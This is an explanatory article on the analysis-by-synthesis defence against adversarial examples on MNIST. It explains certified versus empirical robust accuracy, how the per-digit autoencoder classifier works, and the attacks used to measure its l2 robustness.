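# The Analysis-by-Synthesis Defence on MNIST: Measured Robustness and Certified Guarantees

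## What do robust accuracy and certified accuracy measure?

Analysis by synthesis (ABS) is a method for recognising handwritten digits. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An ordinary neural network maps pixels straight to a label, whereas ABS learns one model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best reconstructs the image. The paper reports that ABS kept 80% accuracy under all the attacks tried with changes up to a length of 1.5, but that the length up to which a guarantee could be derived averaged only 0.69. These figures can both be right because attacks give an upper bound on the model's true robustness, while proofs give a lower bound.

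### MNIST and adversarial examples

MNIST is a public collection of scanned digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so a program receives 784 numbers, which researchers scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most pixels are at or very near 0 or 1. Recognising the digits is easy by current standards. The plain network that Schott and colleagues used as a baseline labelled 99.1% of the test images correctly.

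That kind of accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how a classifier handles deliberately altered images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found a hard-to-see one for every image they tried. Two of their small MNIST networks made errors on only about 1.6% of ordinary test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel for one network and 0.065 for the other reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in either network. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, so a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still misclassify images very close to the originals.

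### How large is a change of 1.5?

Researchers mostly use three measures of how far an altered image lies from the original, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set them out side by side:

- l0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- l2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares, take the square root.
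- l-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three. For anything else they come apart.

The l2 radius, written ε, is the largest Euclidean length that an attacker's change to the image may have. At ε = 1.5, the squared pixel changes may add up to 2.25. Flipping a pixel completely adds 1 to that sum, so the attacker can flip two pixels completely and a third halfway. Alternatively, the attacker can shift 36 pixels by 0.25 each, or all 784 by about 0.054 (1.5 divided by 28, the square root of 784). In these units, the average changes that defeated the two networks of Szegedy and colleagues were roughly 1.6 and 1.8. A radius of 1.5 is therefore only about what it took to fool a small network with no defence, using the search methods of 2013.

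A radius in one measure does not translate into a radius in another. Schott and colleagues also tested at l-infinity 0.3, where an attacker may shift every pixel by up to 0.3. Shifting them all by the full 0.3 gives an l2 length of 8.4, far outside the l2 budget of 1.5. But the same attacker cannot flip one pixel completely, a change that has an l2 length of 1 and so fits within the l2 budget.

### The smallest adversarial change

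The true radius r(x) of a test image x is the length of the shortest change that makes the classifier mislabel the image while keeping its pixels between 0 and 1. If the classifier already mislabels the unaltered image, r(x) is 0. If r(x) is greater than ε, no attacker with budget ε can succeed on this image.

r(x) is very hard to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, note that the problem is NP-complete for the most common type of network, so no efficient method exists if, as conjectured, P ≠ NP. They proved under the same conjecture that, for one way of measuring length, no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation. Exact solvers have worked on small networks, and *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) puts the limit at the time at a few hundred nodes. Researchers therefore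 compute upper and lower bounds on r(x).

A successful attack gives an upper bound on r(x). If a search finds a mislabelled image at distance 1.9 from the original, then r(x) is at most 1.9, regardless of how the search worked or whether anyone understands the classifier. If the search finds nothing, r(x) could still be anything. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst example.

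A proof gives a lower bound on r(x). Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees for individual images. Suppose, for illustration, that the correct digit's score leads the runner-up's by 6, and one can prove that the lead never shrinks by more than 10 per unit of distance. Then no change shorter than 0.6 can overturn the decision, so r(x) is at least 0.6. If the lead actually shrinks by at most 5 per unit, the image is safe up to 1.2, and the original bound was correct but pessimistic. Nearly all certificates are somewhat pessimistic in this way, because the calculation replaces an intractable quantity with a looser bound that is easier to compute.

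For every image, then, the proved radius is at most the true radius, which is at most the radius at which an attack succeeded.

### From one image to a test set

Fix a radius ε and count images. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that no permitted change can turn into an error. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under what *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls a "fixed" set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters the label. (With randomized smoothing, where the classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, the proof holds only with high probability.)

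An image with a valid certificate is truly robust, and a truly robust image survives every attack. Hence, for the same classifier, test images, measure and radius:

**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy**

Here are ten invented images, with l2 radii. Image 4 is the one from the example above.

| Image | Proved radius | True radius | Attack radius | At ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
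| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong before any change |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | attack succeeds |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | attack succeeds |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | vulnerable, but the attack misses it |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | vulnerable, but the attack misses it |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | safe, without proof |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | safe, without proof |
| 8 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | safe, without proof |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | safe, with proof |
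| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | safe, with proof |

At radius 1.5 the certified accuracy is 20%, the true robust accuracy is 50% and the empirical robust accuracy is 70%. In practice the true robust accuracy is unknown, and we could say only that it lies between 20% and 70%. A better attack might find adversarial examples for images 4 and 5 and lower the empirical figure to 50%, but no attack can lower it further. Better proofs might raise the certified accuracy, also to 50% at most. At radius 1.0 the certified accuracy is 30% and the true and empirical robust accuracies are both 80%, but we couldn't tell that they match from the certified and empirical figures alone.

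Papers often summarise a whole column with one number. The proved radii above have a mean of 0.83. The median adversarial distance, the radius at which the attacks reduce accuracy to 50%, is 1.9. Neither number is an accuracy, and you can't tell from either how many images survive at 1.5. Two of the ten images are certified at 1.5, even though the mean proved radius is only 0.83.

The gap between the invented columns is realistic. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same comparison for ten real MNIST images, using l-infinity distance. The attack succeeded at radii 1.5 to 5 times the proved radii for networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on attacked images), and at less than 1.5 times the proved radii for networks trained to be certifiable.

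Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single misclassified image inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. One more adversarial example doesn't contradict an empirical figure of 70%, because that figure already allows for failures. A simple test of a certificate is therefore to attack the classifier and check that its accuracy under attack doesn't fall below its certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports such a check with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy at every radius. A lower accuracy under attack would have refuted the certificate, but this result doesn't prove it correct.

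### A case where the true figure is known

The values in the middle column are known for a few MNIST networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates the question of whether any permitted change causes an error as an optimisation problem that a solver can settle. For each of the 10,000 test images, the solver returned either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The table gives the results for four networks of the same design, each trained to resist changes within a different l-infinity radius. The certified column uses the best certificate published before this paper, and the empirical column uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error.

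| l-infinity radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

In every row, the values follow the order the inequality requires. At radius 0.1, the attack overstates robustness by about a quarter of a percentage point, so its estimate is nearly right, while the certificate understates robustness by 1.4 points. At 0.4, these errors grow to almost 10 points and 13.5 points. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose true radius was close to the radius being tested.

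These networks are a favourable case for both certification and attack. Their training made certificates easier to obtain, and PGD works well on them because it can follow how their output changes with the input. When Tjeng and colleagues tested small networks that had not been trained for a particular certificate, the best proved l-infinity radius was less than half the true one. Attacks at the time often overestimated robust accuracy by much more than 10 points.

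### Why both figures came into use

Researchers first measured robustness by attacking networks, but the results often proved unreliable. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks, one for each measure of distance, and succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the 0.5% reflected the limits of the older attacks.

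*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network fully, but seven owed their apparent strength to gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient, without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that worked around this reduced six of the seven defences, each taken on its own, to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and partly defeated the seventh. The paper also notes that an attacker needs to find only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

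Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up. Their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. This figure was also an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. After so many other defences had been broken, people had reason to want a guarantee that would hold against stronger attacks.

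Certificates provided guarantees only at small radii. Hein and Andriushchenko reached an average l2 guarantee of 0.48 on MNIST, according to Schott and colleagues, which is too small to cover turning a single black pixel mid-grey. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with 4.2% error on unaltered digits and proved that no l-infinity change up to 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. It remained unclear how much of that 35% was real weakness and how much was slack in the proof. On a network trained by this method, even the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, with up to 20 minutes per image, could only place the true error between 14.4% and 30.8%. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) reports that earlier work had certified adversarially trained networks on MNIST at l-infinity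 radii such as 0.05, a sixth of the radius at which Mądry and colleagues had measured 89% robust accuracy.

Researchers publishing a defence in 2018 could therefore report attack results at a meaningful radius, which a later paper might overturn, or a proof at a radius too small to matter much. Schott and colleagues reported both for ABS.

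## How does analysis by synthesis classify a digit?

An ordinary classifier learns to tell the digits apart, which requires much less information than learning what each digit looks like. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, using a standard MNIST network with an error rate of 0.94%. They started from random noise, changed pixels at random, and kept the images that the network labelled most confidently. In fewer than 50 rounds, every run produced images that look like static to a person but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

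A second search, which favoured regular shapes, suggested why the network was fooled. Images it labelled as 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it labelled as 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half. Such a bar is good evidence for a 2 when the only alternatives are the other nine digits, and the training did not require the rest of the 2 to be present. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra class, but the search found new ones even after many repetitions.

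Adversarial training does not fix this. Schott and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, by far the most successful defence of its time against l-infinity changes, also classifies unrecognisable images with high certainty.

Analysis by synthesis (ABS) scores an image by how well it matches a model of a whole digit. A lone bar looks little like a complete 2, so it should get a low score as a 2. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis*, the first version of the ABS paper, illustrate the idea with a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered until a network labels it a bus. A check that works backwards, from "bus" to what a bus looks like, would find no bus features in the picture. They suggest that feedback connections in the human visual cortex may perform a similar check.

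This is a reason to expect better behaviour, but does not guarantee it. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which compared ABS and other classifiers with human judgements, points out that various deep generative models assign high likelihood to images from outside their training data if those images have low-level statistics close to the average.

### Why not clean the image first?

Earlier defences also used generative models, but only to prepare the image for an ordinary classifier. *Defense-GAN* (2018) uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns random latent vectors (short lists of numbers) into realistic images. The defence searches for the generated image closest to the input and passes it to the classifier. This removes any adversarial change that the generator cannot reproduce.

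Schott and colleagues had two objections to such projection defences. First, many adversarial examples already look like natural images, so projecting them onto natural images may barely change them. Second, the classifier that receives the projected image is as vulnerable as before, so an attacker only needs an input whose projection the classifier gets wrong.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) gives a reason why the generator and the classifier can fail together. The two are trained separately and may rely on very different features, so an image can be realistic by the generator's standard and still lie in a region where the classifier makes mistakes. Schott and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues for the claim that none of the projection defences had proved effective. That is slightly too strong for Defense-GAN, the one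 that Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated.

ABS fits ten generators to the image, one per digit, and labels the image with the digit whose generator fits best. It has no separate classifier, unlike Defense-GAN, which fits one generator of all digits and then needs a second network to classify the result.

### Bayes' rule

The step from "how well does this digit's model fit?" to a label is Bayes' rule. Write x for the image (784 numbers) and y for a digit. Then

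**p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)**

Here p(y | x) is the probability that image x shows the digit y, which an ordinary network estimates directly. The likelihood p(x | y) is how probable x is among images of the digit y, p(y) is how common the digit is, and p(x) is how probable the image is overall.

The last term is the same for all ten digits, so it doesn't affect which one ranks highest. The digits are about equally common in MNIST, so p(y) has little effect either. The classifier should therefore pick the digit with the highest likelihood, which is the one under which the image is most probable.

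### A lower bound on the likelihood

There is no known formula for p(x | y) for human handwriting, so ABS learns an approximation with ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Schott and colleagues trained each one only on the roughly 6,000 images of its digit.

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The decoder turns a latent vector z, which has 8 numbers in ABS, into an image G(z). The encoder estimates which latent vectors could have produced a given image x. It outputs a normal distribution q(z | x), with a mean and a width for each of the 8 numbers.

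The model treats an image as the result of two random steps. First, draw z from the standard normal distribution p(z), in which each of the 8 numbers usually lies within 2 of zero. Then decode z and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The likelihood of an image sums over every latent vector that might lie behind it (the digit y drops out of the notation, because each autoencoder handles only one):

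**log p(x) = log ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz**

This integral has no practical exact solution, and nearly all latent vectors contribute next to nothing, since they decode to images quite unlike x. The encoder helps by proposing the few that matter. Multiplying and dividing by q(z | x) turns the integral into an average over the encoder's proposals, written E_q:

**log p(x) = log E_q [ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) ]**

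The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Hence

**log p(x) ≥ E_q [ log p(x | z) ] − KL[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ]**

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the proposed latent vectors decode to images close to x. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the encoder's proposals for this image differ from the standard normal distribution, and is zero only if the two match. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the bound. Schott and colleagues started with the KL term at ten times its normal weight and lowered it to normal over 50 passes through the data.

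Because the pixel noise is normal, the reconstruction term has a simple form:

**log p(x | z) = −‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) + constant**

The double bars denote Euclidean length, so a good fit means a small l2 distance between the image and its reconstruction. The attacker's budget is also measured in l2 distance.

Both networks are small, with four convolutional layers each. Schott and colleagues chose 8 latent numbers while tuning the model towards 99% accuracy on unaltered images. Such a short vector also restricts the images a decoder can produce. Its outputs form an 8-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and random noise lies far from that surface.

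### Searching for the best reconstruction

The fastest way to score a new image after training would be to run it through each encoder. Li and colleagues do this in a similar family of classifiers, which they call deep Bayes. For each digit, the encoder proposes 10 latent vectors, and a weighted average over them approximates the likelihood. Every step has a gradient, so standard attacks apply directly.

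Schott and colleagues rejected this shortcut because the encoder is itself an ordinary neural network and an attacker can fool it. A small change to the image could make it propose the wrong latent vectors, and the correct digit would then get a poor reconstruction although its decoder could draw a good one. ABS therefore uses the encoders only in training. At test time it searches each decoder's latent space for the vector with the highest score:

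**ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ½‖z‖² ] + constant**

The ½‖z‖² term is what remains of the KL term once the width of the latent distribution is fixed, and it penalises unusual latent vectors. Without it, the decoder for 4 could produce something like a 9 from a latent vector far from any used in its training. The formula also replaces the average over latent vectors with the single best one, so the score is no longer strictly a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though it is used the same way to compare digits.

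For each digit, ABS decodes 8,000 random latent vectors and keeps the one with the best score. It then refines this vector with 50 steps of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, while keeping the image and the decoder fixed. (The first version of the paper used 10,000 draws and 20 steps.) Gradient descent from a single arbitrary start might settle on a vector that scores better than its neighbours but worse than one further away, and the random draws make this less likely. Schott and colleagues call the procedure exact inference to distinguish it from the encoder's guess, but it can still miss the best vector, in which case the digit's score is too low.

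Some algebra shows why such a classifier might resist small changes. Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the image, and hold a digit's reconstruction G fixed for the moment. The squared error becomes

**‖G − x‖² − 2 δ·(G − x) + ‖δ‖²**

The last term is the same for all ten digits, so it does not affect their ranking. The middle term, a dot product, favours one digit over another only to the extent that δ points from one reconstruction towards the other. Faint static spread over the whole image hardly points in that direction. To turn a 4 into a 9, the attacker has to add ink roughly where the 9 has it and the 4 does not, which uses up the l2 budget quickly. Schott and colleagues derived their provable radius from the same reconstruction term, without assuming that the reconstructions stay fixed.

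### From scores to confidence

The digit with the highest score is the prediction. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if all ten models fit an image very badly but one fits slightly less badly, that model's digit can still get a probability near 1. With softmax, ABS would therefore repeat the overconfidence it was designed to avoid.

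Schott and colleagues therefore added an offset η:

**p(y | x) = (exp(α ℓ_y(x)) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α ℓ_c(x)) + η)**

The sum runs over all ten digits c, and α sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. For an image far from the data, the exponentials shrink to almost zero and leave only the offsets η, so each digit gets a probability of 10%. With α = 440 and η = 0.000039, the median confidence in the predicted digit is 90%.

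The offset η is the same for every digit, so it never changes which digit scores highest and contributes nothing to ABS's accuracy under attack. Schott and colleagues applied the same formula to the networks they compared with ABS, including the plain one. It protects those networks less, because it flattens the probabilities only when all the scores are low, and an ordinary network need not give an unrecognisable image low scores.

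### An ambiguous digit, step by step

A carelessly written 9 could pass for a 4 if its loop does not quite close. The fits in this example are invented, but α and η have their published values. With 2σ² set to 1 and the constants ignored to simplify the arithmetic, a digit's loss is its squared reconstruction error plus ½‖z‖². Its score is minus the loss divided by 784, the number of pixels. On this scale, α and η give plausible confidences.

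| Digit | Squared error | Latent penalty | Cost | exp(αℓ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 0.00276 | 59% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 0.00157 | 34% |
| 7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 0.00002 | 1.3% |
| each of the other seven | – | – | 30 or more | below 0.0000001 | 0.8% |

The decoder for 4 reconstructs the image more closely than the decoder for 9, but only by using a latent vector that few real 4s would need. The penalty for that vector outweighs the closer match, so ABS labels the image a 9 with 59% confidence and gives the 4 about a third of the probability. An ordinary softmax, without the offset η, would have given 63% and 36%, so the offset makes little difference on a recognisable digit.

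If the input is static instead of a digit, the cost might be 60 for the digit 1 and 70 for each of the other nine. An ordinary softmax would classify the static as a 1 with 97% confidence. With the offset, all ten probabilities are 10.0%, because even the largest exponential is billions of times smaller than η.

### Binary ABS

Binary ABS relies on most MNIST pixels being nearly black or white. It uses the same ten autoencoders and weights as ABS but first rounds every pixel of the test image, to 0 below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. Rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a fully black or white pixel. An l2 perturbation of 1.5 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 0.054, so after rounding it can affect only the few pixels that were already close to 0.5.

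Rounding can also help the attacker. Raising a black pixel to 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the sum of squares, so an attacker limited to an l2 distance of 1.5 (2.25 when squared) can raise nine pixels this way. Rounding then makes all nine fully white, and the decoders receive a change with an l2 length of 3, twice the limit. The plain ABS model would have received the nine pixels as grey. Rounding is thus a strong defence against many tiny changes, such as those l-infinity attacks make, but a doubtful one against a few medium-sized changes.

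Rounding also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In the first version of the paper, the model labelled 99.0% of unaltered test images correctly without rounding and 98.2% with it. (That version calls the model with rounding ABS, which can confuse readers who compare versions.) To improve the accuracy of Binary ABS, Schott and colleagues multiply each digit's score by a separate factor, chosen by a search on the training images. The factor is 0.96 for the digits 1 and 5, 0.98 for 4, 1.001 for 2, 1.03 for 6 and 1.06 for 3. The other four digits' scores are unchanged.

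Because the scores are negative, a factor above 1 counts against a digit. In the units of the example above, a 3 with a score of −10 would fall to −10.6 and lose narrowly to a 5 whose score rises from −11 to −10.56. These factors depart slightly from the pure generative idea, since they serve only to separate the digits better.

### What one prediction costs

For each of the ten digits, the search decodes 8,000 random latent vectors and then runs the decoder once in each of the 50 refinement steps. Classifying one image therefore takes 10 × 8,050 = 80,500 decoder evaluations, 500 of which also require a gradient. A deep Bayes classifier with 10 proposals per digit needs about 100 evaluations, and an ordinary network needs one pass.

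The model is small, so its size does not explain the amount of computation. The published layer sizes imply about 23,000 weights per decoder, excluding biases and normalisation, and about 234,000 across all ten. The plain network that Schott and colleagues used as a baseline has slightly more, about 248,000. Much of the work can also be shared between images. If every image uses the same random latent vectors, a program can decode them once and store the 80,000 results, so each new image takes 80,000 comparisons but only 500 decoder evaluations.

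Adding classes increases the computation, because ABS runs a separate search for each one. With 1,000 classes, it would take about 8 million decoder evaluations per image. *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) describes the same problem in classifiers that recognise an object by reconstructing it, which must repeat the search for the object's pose for every candidate class. Schott and colleagues concede that using one autoencoder per class does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex images, and suggest sharing weights between the autoencoders.

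Rauber (2019), in *Analysis by Synthesis*, published a complete reimplementation of the model. He believes it is equivalent to the original code but does not guarantee it. The experiments in the paper used the original code.

An attacker has to run the search many times, because it gives no ready-made formula for how the scores change with each pixel. *Controversial stimuli* therefore estimates the gradient numerically, by comparing the scores when a pixel is slightly brighter and slightly darker. This takes two predictions for each of the 784 pixels. If every prediction used the full search, a single gradient would take about 126 million decoder evaluations.

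## How was ABS attacked, and how accurate did it stay at each l2 radius?

ABS finds its scores by searching, so an attacker cannot backpropagate from them to the pixels as with an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues instead applied adversarial changes made for another network, ran attacks that use only the predicted label, estimated gradients numerically, and designed an attack that uses ABS's own reconstructions. Together, these attacks reduced the accuracy of ABS from 99.0% to 80% with changes up to an l2 norm of 1.5.

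Each attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. This produces one distance per image, so one run of the attacks gives the accuracy at every radius.

### Attacks that need no gradient

A transfer attack tests a classifier with changes that fool a substitute. Schott and colleagues used their plain network, whose gradients are easy to compute, as the substitute. They found a change δ that fools it, then added larger and larger multiples of δ to the image, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, until the classifier under attack also made an error. This works well only if the two classifiers share weaknesses. ABS and the plain network have little in common, so most of these changes are probably inefficient against ABS.

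Decision-based attacks query the classifier but use only the label it returns. The Boundary attack starts from an image that already gets a different label from the original and moves it towards the original in small random steps. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. The image ends up near the original, just across the boundary between two labels.

The Pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues developed, tries to change as few pixels as possible. It adds black and white specks until the classifier misclassifies the image, then resets the changed pixels to their original values one at a time, as long as the image stays misclassified.

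Gradient masking cannot stop either of these attacks, because they never use a gradient. But they need many model predictions and can get stuck at a larger change to the image than necessary. Schott and colleagues also tried random noise of increasing strength, a weak attack.

### Gradient attacks with estimated gradients

The standard gradient attacks differ mainly in how they choose their steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest decision boundary under that assumption, and repeats.

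To run such attacks on ABS, Schott and colleagues estimated the gradient from the scores. In the first version of the paper they used a published method that tries out random changes. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, write the estimate as

**∇F(x) ≈ (1 / nσ²) · Σ εᵢ F(x + εᵢ)**

Here F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as a wrong digit's lead over the correct one, and each εᵢ is a sample of random noise with standard deviation σ. This ε is unrelated to the radius. Noise samples that raise F get more weight in the sum, so the result points roughly in a direction that increases F.

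Chen and colleagues give n = 50 as a typical number of samples. Estimating one gradient then takes 50 predictions, or about 4 million decoder evaluations if each prediction runs the full search. This takes far less computation than testing all 784 pixels separately, but 50 random directions only roughly approximate the 784-dimensional gradient. Some gradient attacks failed altogether with estimated gradients, and Schott and colleagues left those results out of the first version.

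### The Latent Descent attack

Latent Descent is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. It takes its direction from the images that the decoders produce:

1. Run the normal ABS search on the current image, which gives the best reconstruction and the score for every digit.
2. Pick the wrong digit c with the highest score.
3. Move the image a small step towards that digit's reconstruction, replacing x with (1 − s)·x + s·G_c(z_c).
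4. Classify the new image. If ABS still gets it right, return to step 1 and search again, since the reconstructions may have changed and another digit may now be the closest rival.
5. When ABS makes an error, search between this image and the original for a shorter change that still causes the error.

In the first version of the paper, the step size s was 0.0001. At that size, moving an image halfway to a fixed reconstruction takes about 6,900 steps, and each step includes a search for all ten digits. A Latent Descent step still takes much less computation than one based on an estimated gradient, since Chen and colleagues count one search for the Latent Descent step and 50 for the other.

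Latent Descent moves the image straight towards G_c, which raises digit c's score as fast as possible if the search has found the best latent vector. Making the correct digit fit worse would also help an attacker, but Latent Descent does not account for this.

A simplified example shows how far an image has to move towards a rival digit's reconstruction before its label flips. Suppose the correct digit's reconstruction is at distance 3 from the image and the closest rival's is at distance 6, so their squared errors are 9 and 36. Suppose also that the two reconstructions lie at right angles to each other as seen from the image, stay fixed during the attack, and have equal latent penalties. Moving the image a distance d towards the rival changes the rival's squared error to (6 − d)² and the correct digit's to 9 + d². The two are equal at d = 2.25, where the label flips.

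The shortest change that flips the label is parallel to the line from the correct reconstruction to the rival's and has length (36 − 9) / (2√45), or about 2.01. At a radius of 2.1, Latent Descent would therefore miss an adversarial example. In the real attack, the reconstructions move as the image changes, so the numbers would differ, but Latent Descent is still not guaranteed to find the shortest change. Chen and colleagues later found shorter changes by using a different attack on a version of ABS that distinguishes only two digits.

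### Results at radius 1.5

At l2 radius 1.5, three attacks lowered the accuracy of Schott and colleagues' ABS model the most. Two general attacks, the Boundary attack and DeepFool with estimated gradients, each reduced it to 83%. Latent Descent, which was built specifically for ABS, was slightly weaker and reduced it to 85%.

The combined accuracy of 80% is based on the strongest attack for each image, so an image counts as correct only if it survives every attack. For example, if Latent Descent fools ABS on an image at distance 1.8, the Boundary attack at 1.4 and DeepFool at 1.6, the image's distance is 1.4, and it counts as an error at radius 1.5. The combined accuracy is therefore lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

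One can also work out how far the attacks agree. The Boundary attack and DeepFool each produced errors on 17% of images, and all attacks together did so on 20%. At least 14% of the images must therefore have fallen to both. (All these figures include the 1% that ABS gets wrong without any attack.)

Schott and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on five other classifiers. The table omits one, a plain network that rounds its input. It includes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

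| Classifier | Accuracy at l2 radius 1.5, all attacks combined |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 35% |
| Binary ABS | 39% |
| Nearest neighbour | 53% |
| ABS | 80% |

Mądry and colleagues trained their network to resist l-infinity changes, so its 35% comes from a test it wasn't trained for. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a more useful comparison because, like ABS, it classifies by l2 distance to examples of each digit. It can compare an image only with stored training images, while each ABS decoder can produce new variants of its digit. The nearest-neighbour classifier came second in this table even though it wasn't designed as a defence, which suggests that some of ABS's l2 robustness comes from comparing images by l2 distance.

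Binary ABS did much worse than ABS, probably because rounding turns a black pixel fully white once an attacker raises it just past halfway.

Schott and colleagues do not state how many test images they attacked. If the images were sampled randomly, the 80% would have a margin of error (at 95% confidence) of about 8 percentage points with 100 images, 2.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 10,000. The lead of ABS over the other classifiers is too large to be due to sampling error at any of these sample sizes, but the 4-point gap between Binary ABS and Mądry and colleagues' network might be.

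Other researchers can repeat the attacks or try new ones, because Schott and colleagues released the trained model. A tutorial, Foolbox's *Model Zoo*, shows how to download it and attack it with a few lines of code. (Foolbox is a library of attacks, which Schott and colleagues used for their own tests.)

### Accuracy by l2 radius

The reported accuracy of ABS is 99% at an l2 radius of 0 and 80% at 1.5. The median adversarial distance is 2.3, so accuracy at that radius is 50%.

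Accuracy can only fall or stay level as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. The accuracies at two radii therefore limit the accuracy at any radius between them.

| l2 radius | Accuracy of ABS under all attacks | How the value was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | reported accuracy on unaltered images |
| 0.5 | 80% to 99% | limits from radii 0 and 1.5 |
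| 1.0 | 80% to 99% | limits from radii 0 and 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 80% | reported |
| 2.0 | 50% to 80% | limits from radii 1.5 and 2.3 |
| 2.3 | 50% | reported median adversarial distance |
| 2.5 and above | 50% or less | limit from radius 2.3 |

These are empirical robust accuracies, so the true values may be lower. Schott and colleagues could prove robustness up to a radius of 0.69 on average. Linear interpolation between the reported points gives about 86% at radius 1.0 and 61% at 2.0, but the curve may not be straight. Rauber released the raw data behind the full curves, with one file for each distance measure, which can be used to get more precise figures.

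In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) list ABS at 80% for l2 radius 2.0, but their footnote explains that they copied the number from Schott and colleagues, who had measured it at 1.5. The same table has a row for l1 distance, the sum of all the pixel changes, with a radius of 10, but the ABS figures in that row come from tests in which the attacker could change up to 12 pixels.

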